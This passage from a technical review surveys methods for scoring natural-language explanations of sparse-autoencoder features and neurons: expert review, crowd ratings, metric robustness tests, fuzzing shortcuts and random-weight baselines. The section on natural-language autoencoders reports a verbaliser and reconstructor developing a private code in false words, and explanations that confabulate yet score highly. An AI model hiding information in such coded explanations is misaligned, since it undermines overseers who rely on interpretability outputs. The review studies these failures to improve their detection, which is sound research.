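| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Poor features could explain why the best score falls from 91.6% to 76.7%, but not why the experts did so much worse than Delphi on the same features. The experts were furthest behind the better automatic method, by almost 22 points, on the most concentrated features, which should be the easiest to describe. The post's figures don't support its statement that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse.

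A better explanation for the experts' low scores is that the scorer handles qualifications badly, as Parkhamchuk and Payne acknowledge. The embedding scores support this, since the experts were less than two points behind on the one measure that doesn't use a scorer. But embedding scores compare overall meaning and barely reflect qualifications, so they would also miss any that were wrong.

Even the fall in the best score may come partly from the scorer, because diffuse features need more complicated explanations. As *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out, any score that depends on a written explanation reflects the quality of both the explanation and the feature. To separate the two, people could apply the experts' explanations to the same test texts. If they did much better than Claude Haiku 4.5, the scorer would be at fault.

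Such a test would also provide independent evidence that the experts' explanations are better. The main argument now is that they meet the five criteria, but the experts wrote them to meet those criteria.

With these scores as its target, the agent tested four theories about feature 7 over five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain. It rarely amplified features, the tool intended for output-centric ones, because the results didn't raise its scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent. The agent was also expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or about $6,400 to $28,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

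### Separating bad features from bad explanations

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a review tool meant to show whether a failure comes from the feature or from its explanation. Reviewers use it to sort each feature into one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| well explained | the explanations capture what the activating texts share | none |
| missed syntax | they omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | explainer |
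| missed context | they omit a shared topic, field or tone | explainer |
| noisy activation | the activating texts have no coherent pattern | SAE |
| incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE |

Kim and colleagues tested the tool on 16,384 SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 activating texts, five from each of four activation levels. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained every feature. The review has three stages.

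1. The reviewer compares features with similar directions. One expert found a feature that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. The explanations looked faithful separately, and the arbitrary division was visible only when the expert compared the two features.
2. For the remaining features, the reviewer looks for a pattern in the activating texts and checks whether the explanations capture it.
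3. If they don't, the reviewer decides whether they missed syntax, missed context or had no pattern to find.

At each stage, a classifier learns from the reviewer's decisions and applies what it learned to features the reviewer hasn't seen. The tool recommends typical cases first, then cases where the classifier has low confidence, and finally cases that several classifiers label differently.

Agreement among the explainers serves as a substitute for a known correct answer. The tool splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If an explainer wrote $p$ phrases, each has a weight of $1/p$. With $N$ explainers, the agreement score is

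$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1}\, W_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of explainers that contributed to group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of its phrases. Suppose one explainer wrote "typos", another wrote "misspelled words" and "informal writing", and the third wrote "medical terms". The group about spelling has two explainers and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes $\tfrac12 \times 1.5 = 0.75$. The other groups have one explainer each and contribute nothing. The agreement score is 0.75/3, or 0.25. If all three had written only about spelling, the score would be 1.

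In the last two stages, the classifier predicts a category from 11 numbers, some of which measure agreement. The reviewer also sees the groups of phrases, with the most widely shared ones highlighted, and can check whether they match the pattern in the texts.

Agreement among explainers can't reveal a mistake they all make. Three explainers who saw only texts about coffee would probably all write "coffee" for a feature that also fires on "coffin". Agreement can also influence the reviewer. One expert who read the phrases the explainers shared before reading the texts later reversed three decisions. The two experts who read the texts first did not have this problem.

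Three experts each spent about two hours on the review. The table shows how many features each expert categorised by hand, then the totals after the classifier categorised the rest.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| categorised by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
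| missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE rather than the explainers. All three experts' results fit this pattern, but a classifier assigned more than 99% of the categories in each set. The experts put 18% to 24% of the features they categorised by hand under noisy activation, compared with close to 45% of all features, including those the classifier categorised. The tool didn't choose the hand-categorised features at random, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole dictionary.

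To check accuracy, one of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 independently categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand, and the author then decided the final answers. Kim and colleagues used the macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| a rule that uses only automatic measures | 0.36 |
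| one expert's full results | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| one expert's decisions by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| one expert's classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| all three experts combined | 0.62 |

Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts, but the combined score is no higher than the score for the decisions individual experts made by hand. Combining experts does improve on a single expert's full results, mostly because another expert's decisions replace classifier predictions. That replacement isn't possible for the roughly 16,150 features that no expert categorised.

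The review was most useful for finding noisy features. The experts' results identified 67% to 87% of them, while the automatic rule identified only 10% and classified 58% as well explained. Many explanations therefore pass automatic scoring even though experts see no pattern in the texts that activate the feature.

A feature may have a pattern even when reviewers find none, because they saw only activating texts, and output-centric features can look random in such texts. Kim and colleagues accept that these features may need their own category, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found seven of them in a sample of 50. One of the experts also wanted to enter new text and see whether a feature fired, which the tool doesn't allow. Reviewers can also see patterns where none exist, as the judges in the BERT study sometimes did with random sentences.

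### One label for 101 features

An expert label can be accurate and still fit many features. For example, "apostrophes" would fit all three features that Cunningham and colleagues found. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often experts reuse labels, using 722 features that an earlier project had labeled. The features came from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, a small open model, and had only 235 different labels. About 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns".

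McCann expresses this in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Picking out one of $N$ features takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, someone who reads that label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to identify the right one. The average over all features is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

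The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits, about a third.

These figures probably exaggerate how often labels would repeat in a whole dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote the labels for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they were looking for features that help a model make verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Of the 15 most common labels in the data, 13 are about grammatical number, and those 13 cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. The other two are "she" and "he", which fit another part of the project, on removing gender bias from a classifier. A random sample of features would cover many more topics.

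Many of the features that share a label also come from different dictionaries. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of 5.6 in each. Anyone who looks up a feature already knows which dictionary it comes from. If the features were evenly spread, knowing this would reduce the uncertainty about which "plural nouns" feature is meant from 6.7 bits to 2.5. But some labels, such as "she" (ten features) and "he" (nine), repeat within one layer and component.

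Counting only identical labels as matches understates how many features share an explanation. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels, though they seem to mean much the same. Together they cover 41 features.

The labels, which average three words, also leave out some of what the experts knew. Seventy features have additional notes. Notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific text or several languages, which would help tell these features apart. So part of the reuse comes from keeping labels short.

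McCann expects automatic labels to repeat at least as often but didn't measure this. Identical wording may be rarer in practice, because automatic explanations can be much longer, like the 89-word one for feature 44. But a label that is worded differently from the others may still not identify its feature.

Detection scores don't measure whether a label distinguishes its feature from others, so McCann proposes a discrimination score that uses the feature's closest neighbours as the comparison.

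1. For feature $f$, find the $k$ features whose activating texts overlap most with its own.
2. For each neighbour $g$, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.
3. Give a language model the explanation of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature it describes. Call the answer $J$.
4. Compute the share of pairs in which $J(t^+) > J(t^-)$, averaged over the neighbours.

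Suppose one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour fires on plural nouns in news reports. The label "plural nouns" fits both kinds of text equally well, so it would score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

McCann proposed this score but did not run it, so there are no results showing how well it works. The score also can't compare two features that always fire on the same texts. Ronge and colleagues' test of five coffee features had a similar purpose.

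McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. But an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding any unusual word to the label, even if the word didn't help identify the feature.

### Ratings from people who are not experts

Raters hired on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk cost far less than experts. They usually see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the explanation fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this test measures only recall. The label "an object" would score well for almost any neuron in an image network, because raters never see the objects that leave the neuron inactive.

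Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, estimate the correlation between raters' judgements and a neuron's activation across a whole collection of images. Judging all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600. A small random sample is not a reliable substitute because it may contain no images of a rare concept.

Their solution is to select images unevenly and correct for this afterwards. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates which images contain the concept. Raters then see more of the images likely to affect the correlation, such as those that activate the neuron strongly and seem to contain the concept. If the selection makes an image ten times as likely to appear, its rating counts a tenth as much. This reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

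Raters also make mistakes. The study estimated that a rater was wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images and raters make this error on all kinds of images, only about 3% of their "yes" answers are correct. Taking the majority of three answers helps but ignores how rare the concept is, so Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule. With a starting probability of 5%, two "yes" answers out of three raise the probability that the concept is present to only 15%, and three raise it to 66%. In another version, SigLIP supplies the starting probability for each image.

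Together, the two techniques made ratings about 40 times cheaper. The researchers spent $2,160 to evaluate 1,000 explanations, which five methods had produced for 100 neurons in each of two image networks. Three people rated each of 180 images per neuron.

The best average correlation was only about 0.2. The most accurate method was Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, described earlier, although each could name only one concept in this comparison. The researchers think it did best because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. Two newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the inputs that cause the strongest activations and produce explanations that are too specific.

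The size of the lead is less certain because the winning method learns from SigLIP's estimates, which also guided the selection of images and the interpretation of the ratings. Part of its advantage may come from that overlap. An explanation can also be right despite a low correlation, because raters answer yes or no, while a neuron's activation can vary a great deal among images that contain the same concept.

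Human raters improved the estimates only modestly for their cost. Using SigLIP alone gave an error only about 15% higher than that of the human study. Crowd ratings let people check judgements that a model would otherwise make alone, but they suit concepts that anyone can recognise in a picture. Few crowd workers could judge whether a language-model feature anticipates the next token.

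## Whether automatic scores notice a bad explanation

Experts and paid raters can check a few hundred explanations, but a dictionary may have a million features, so most explanations only get an automatic score. That score is useful only if it falls when the explanation gets worse. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, experts' explanations scored well below automatic ones, which gives some reason to doubt the scores, but nobody knows the correct explanations of those features. Researchers can run a cleaner test by taking an explanation that fits and damaging it by a known amount to see whether the score falls.

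### Damaging a label on purpose

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applies this test to 18 metrics. The researchers represent a label as a list with a one for each input that fits the label and a zero for each input that doesn't. They take the best label for a unit and corrupt its list in two ways.

In the missing labels test, each 1 has a one-half chance of becoming a 0, which makes the label too narrow, like "black cats" for a unit that fires on all cats. In the extra labels test, random 0s become 1s until the number of 1s doubles, which makes the label too broad, like "animals" for the same unit. A metric passes if each kind of damage lowers its score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

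Suppose a feature fires on 100 texts in a collection of 10,000. The correct label fits exactly those 100. A label that is too narrow fits only 50 of them, and one that is too broad fits all 100 plus another 100 where the feature doesn't fire.

| | Correct label | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| fits, feature fires | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| fits, feature silent | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| does not fit, feature fires | 0 | 50 | 0 |
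| does not fit, feature silent | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |

Half of the texts that fit the broad label are wrong, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.995. The label is right about all 100 texts that activate the feature, and its 100 mistakes hardly matter among the 9,900 silent ones. If a share $\gamma$ of all texts activates the feature, doubling the label in this way lowers balanced accuracy by

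$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

This is 0.33 for a feature that fires on 40% of texts, 0.005 for one that fires on 1%, and 0.00005 for one that fires on 0.01%. F1 falls by a third in all three cases, because its formula leaves out the texts that neither fit the label nor activate the feature. Whether a metric can detect the damage therefore depends mostly on how it treats these texts, which nearly always form a very large group because SAE features fire rarely.

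The researchers ran both tests on real units from vision and language models. For some of the metrics, the table gives the share of units whose score fell.

| Metric | Narrowed label | Broadened label | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
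| inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | no |
| correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |

AUC is the chance that an input on which the unit fires fits the label better than one on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Three other metrics pass: cosine similarity, intersection over union (which always ranks labels in the same order as F1) and the area under the precision-recall curve. However, adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations can ruin cosine similarity but doesn't change correlation.

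Detection and fuzzing scores are usually balanced accuracies or AUCs, so these results suggest that both scores often miss overly broad labels. In the example, a detection test with 50 random silent texts would include an average of only 0.5 texts from the 100 that wrongly fit the broad label.

OpenAI's simulation score is also a correlation, but it often doesn't drop when a label is made too broad, because it is computed on a mixture of top and random excerpts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested a version that used 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones. Broadening the label lowered the score in only 22.6% of simulations for an ideal unit that fires on 1% of inputs, and in 2.7% for one that fires on 0.1%. These figures are close to the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one that only the broader label covers. The same sampling problem hid false explanations of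 GPT-2 XL neurons. Giving the oversampled inputs less weight would correct this problem.

Inverse AUC has the opposite fault, in that it often fails to fall when the label becomes too narrow. It compares a unit's activations on inputs that fit the label with its activations on other inputs, much as Puri and colleagues' clarity score does. Using it with texts written by a language model makes sense because the random texts in the comparison may also contain the concept, and a metric sensitive to this would penalise a correct label. But an evaluation that relies on such a metric needs a separate measure of recall.

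Random changes to a label only approximate the ways labels go wrong. For the output neurons of one image classifier, the researchers also broadened each label to a real superclass from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results "essentially identical", and the same metrics passed, but balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons, compared with none when the added examples were random. The superclasses may often have been more than twice the size of the original class, which would make the change easier to detect.

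The researchers also checked the metrics on units with a known function, such as the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. F1 reached 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation reached 0.88 on all inputs but only 0.66 on the mixture of top and random inputs, though some of that loss may come from using just 50 inputs. Output neurons may also be easier to label than units inside a network.

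Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, because the damage they test for is severe. Smaller faults barely change the scores, even on metrics that pass. If one web address in 20 is Twitter's, the label "web addresses" still has an F1 score of 0.97 for the feature that fires on all the others, so a researcher is unlikely to look for the exception.

### Answering fuzzing items without the explanation

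A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 small SAE. A typical run has 25 short texts with marked tokens, and the feature fires in 20 of them.

Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, at the centre, in 91.3% of them. It marks every token with at least 30% of the text's highest activation, so the centre token is nearly always marked. For the silent texts, it picks which tokens to mark with a random-number generator that restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same positions in every silent text of a run, almost never at the centre.

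A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the explanation or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read both.

The first figure depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the marks in the silent texts were in random positions instead, the same rule would score 0.880 on average and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. We would expect a drop of about this size, because silent texts have an average of 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, so random placement would mark the centre, and cause a wrong yes, about a fifth of the time.

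Another shortcut is to count the marks in each text, which is enough to score 0.969 regardless of where the marks are. The software gives each silent text as many marks as the activating texts have active tokens on average, rounded up. But in the activating texts it marks only the stronger activations, an average of 1.9 tokens, so silent texts have more marks on average.

Changing the software can remove one shortcut and leave another. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use texts of 127 tokens in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores 0.552 on them. Counting marks scores 0.981, while the language models score 0.794. These runs cover only 12 features. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in silent texts, so answering yes whenever that position has no mark scores 0.978.

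These rules don't prove that the language models took a shortcut. A rule's score measures how much the test items reveal, and a scorer may not use all of that information. For example, the files in OpenAI's simulation data list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations average 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used it.

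In fuzzing, the scorers did see the marks, so Chen looked for items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Among the first 50 features, there were 16 such items for each of three scorers. In 11 of them, the feature fired but the centre had no mark, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10. In the other five, the feature did not fire but the centre had a mark, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one. On these few items, the scorers followed the explanation rather than the position of the marks. It is less clear whether they counted the marks. They did better on features where counting marks also worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the count, or these features may fire more sharply and be easier to judge.

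Training a scorer on such data increases the risk, because the scorer learns whatever predicts the answer. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's centred texts to predict, with the help of explanations, which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as much. On ordinary passages, where the peak could be anywhere, the network trained with explanations scored 0.193.

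Giving a scorer another feature's explanation directly tests whether it uses the explanation. Chen ran this control on simulation, using 64-token passages cut at random positions.

| Prediction | Correlation with own explanation | Correlation with shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| best single position for all features, without an explanation | 0.015 | – |

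Both models' scores therefore depend almost entirely on the explanation. But Chen didn't run the control on the stored fuzzing runs, so we don't know how much the explanations contributed to the 0.838. Until someone runs it, a high fuzzing score on these items is only weak evidence that a label is good.

Shortcuts matter less for comparing features if they raise all scores equally. Jev's simulation scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred texts and 0.331 on the ordinary passages, with 44 of 49 features scoring lower on the ordinary passages. But the features ranked similarly on both kinds of text, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The texts also differ in length and in their share of silent examples, so centring may not explain the whole difference in average scores. With one scorer and 49 features, the test could easily have missed a partial change in the order.

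### Scores that change when the explanation hardly does

A score should also stay about the same when someone repeats the measurement. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used about 250 features per experiment, from SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, an open model. They changed four choices that papers often treat as details:

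- the collection of text, which was either the Pile (the SAEs' usual training data), C4, Wikipedia or computer code
- the random draw of activating examples from that collection
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the explanation, with its meaning kept the same

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. For each metric, they computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

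$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across conditions. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps the same score across conditions, and van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency. Each cell in the table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

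| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable metric overall, but mainly when the explainer or the wording changed. No metric was reliable when new examples were drawn from the same collection. Simulation and purity scores had no measurable consistency across these draws, even though the explanations stayed similar in meaning. Fuzzing was the most consistent across draws but still poor, and it was the only metric that also changed a lot when the explanation was reworded.

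Some of the instability across text collections may be legitimate. A feature that responds to legal language rarely activates on computer code, so its score ought to change. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as similar general web text. Differences in content are a weaker explanation there, and they don't explain instability between samples from the same collection.

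The ICC can be low even when errors are small. Suppose that features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and each new draw moves a score by about 0.05. The ICC is then 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0025), or 0.14. A researcher could still trust an average over many features and tell a score of 0.8 from one of 0.5, but she couldn't use the scores to decide which of two good labels is better.

For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten features out of 250 share an average of 0.4 features. A researcher who picks the "best explained" features for a study by these scores is therefore picking partly at random.

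The four choices also matter for comparing SAEs, because together they accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE did in every case. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% on Pythia and 62% on Apertus. The type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% and the text collection for 50%.

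This comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares the total of four sources of variance with a single source. The type of SAE may also account for little of the variance because the three types tested are about equally easy to explain, which would not be a fault in the scores. Still, a difference between two papers' scores is weak evidence about their SAEs unless both papers used the same texts, draws and models.

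A stable score can still miss bad labels, and van der Ben and colleagues state that they measured only reliability. Their detection score is an AUC computed on texts that strongly activate the feature and random texts that don't activate it. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, this kind of metric often didn't fall when a label became too broad. The detection score, the most stable of the four, may therefore rate an overly broad label too highly every time.

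### Explanations graded by reconstruction

Some recent methods explain the whole list of activations at one token instead of a single unit, and grade the explanation without a scorer that reads text examples. In a natural-language autoencoder, one language model, the verbaliser, turns the activations into a short text. A second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations. The explanation scores high if the reconstructed activations are close to the originals, and training rewards the verbaliser for high scores.

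Most false claims in such an explanation don't affect the score, as Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found. The study examined a public verbaliser and reconstructor for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model. Let $\tilde r(z)$ be the score of explanation $z$, scaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. To test a claim $c$, another language model replaces it with a false alternative and leaves the rest alone, giving $z_{\neg c}$. The fall in the score is

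$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but changing a specific claim, such as a name, lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. That share is a lower bound, because in a control where the activations did contain a topic, the method recovered it only 28% of the time. The share also depends on editing only the claim. It appeared about seven times as high when Dingeto used a different model that often rewrote the surrounding words too.

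Further changes to the text show what the score does depend on.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.84 |
| paraphrase | 0.75 |
| words in random order | 0.32 |
| content words masked | 0.04 |

An explanation can score highly by getting only the general meaning right. If it correctly identifies a biography of a musician but gets the musician's name wrong, its score barely drops. This is partly because the activations contain few of the specifics. Dingeto fitted simple linear predictors to the activations, and these recovered the general topic about three times as well as specific facts. The verbaliser makes up plausible details in place of the missing ones without lowering the score.

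Another kind of false claim raises the score. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so that it was certain whether each claim was true. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser read the activations at a point before the story mentions what she does or finds. Its explanation scored 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Fall in score when changed |
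|---|---|---|
| "Mia" | Mia | 0.01 |
| "market" | forest | 0.10 |
| "mirror" | compass | 0.11 |
| "paint" | juggle | 0.14 |
| "shell" | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. Joint training had given the verbaliser and reconstructor a private code, in which "market" carried some information about the activations other than its usual meaning. "Paint" is the clearest case, because the activations can't contain an activity that the story hasn't mentioned yet. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of coded words that mattered to the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect, so swapping the reconstructor is a useful check. But in the public Qwen model, the score holds up under paraphrase, which suggests that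 it depends on meaning rather than a code.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of an explanation's claims are false or unfounded. A judge model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text that had produced the activations. In all four public autoencoders tested, the text either contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share was 92.6%. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

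The same explanations were still informative. Given only the explanation, a judge picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. The judge compared claims only with the text, so some unsupported claims may describe something the model was computing, such as a likely next word. That is harder to argue when an explanation makes up a singer's real name.

When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction scores improved. An index combining the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. Researchers had hoped that better reconstruction would mean fewer false claims, because removing a true claim harms reconstruction more than removing a false one.

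The score can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Suppose that activations have length 1, and let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all activations that are compatible with explanation $z$. Lek and colleagues show that the smallest average squared error any reconstructor can reach is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

The error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. If the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the average is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the error remains 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward for adding this information.

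To fix this, Lek and colleagues replace the single reconstruction with a series of tasks. In each one, the reconstructor sees a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose between them. With this reward, explanations remained nearly as informative and false claims increased less during training, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still reward unsupported wording.

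Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that simple predictors can read chosen facts from its activations. An independent predictor can then check an explanation's claims. On Pythia-160M, this check ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without the extra training. The check works only for facts chosen before training. For other words, it did no better than in the ordinary model.

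## Scores given to random networks and random features

Even if a score fell every time an explanation got worse, it would not show whether the explained feature reflects anything the network learned. Researchers test this with a random baseline, running the same procedure on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and comparing the scores.

Suppose that explanations score 0.85 on average for a trained network and 0.84 for a random one. A reader who sees only the 0.85 can't tell which network it came from, so the score is not evidence of learning. A trained network could also score lower than a random one. If explanations score 0.95 for simple features and 0.75 for abstract ones, a random network with only simple features would average 0.95, while a trained network with equal numbers of both would average 0.85.

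### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on five versions of each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
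|---|---|---|
| trained | trained | trained |
| embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | trained |
| all random | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random, but fixed for each token |
| step 0 | Pythia's own weights before training | Pythia's own before training |
| control | trained | new random numbers each time a token occurs |

For each version, they trained SAEs on the residual stream at several depths. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, and kept only the 32 most active features on each token. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and then scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. The score was an AUC, so guessing would give 0.5.

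In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues report the average scores only in graphs, but they also publish scores for individual features of the largest model, two chosen at random from every fourth layer. Each number in the table is the average for eight of these features. The table leaves out step 0.

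| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| all random | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Eight features are too few for precise comparisons, but in this sample the random networks' later layers scored higher than the trained network's. Token entropy, explained below, separates the random networks from the trained one much more clearly.

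### Why an untrained network has explainable features

One feature in layer 24 of the all-random model fires on the word "vegetables". Its explanation names that word and scores 0.96. The explanation is true, even though the network has never learned anything about that word or any other.

This is possible because random weights don't erase the token's identity. The model looks up the same random embedding every time "vegetables" occurs, and the residual stream carries that embedding through to the later layers. An SAE can therefore learn a direction that is active on "vegetables" and little else. The control removes this regularity by giving the word different numbers at each occurrence, and its scores fall to chance even though it uses the trained weights.

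A short calculation shows why a layer of random weights need not destroy such directions. Suppose that the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

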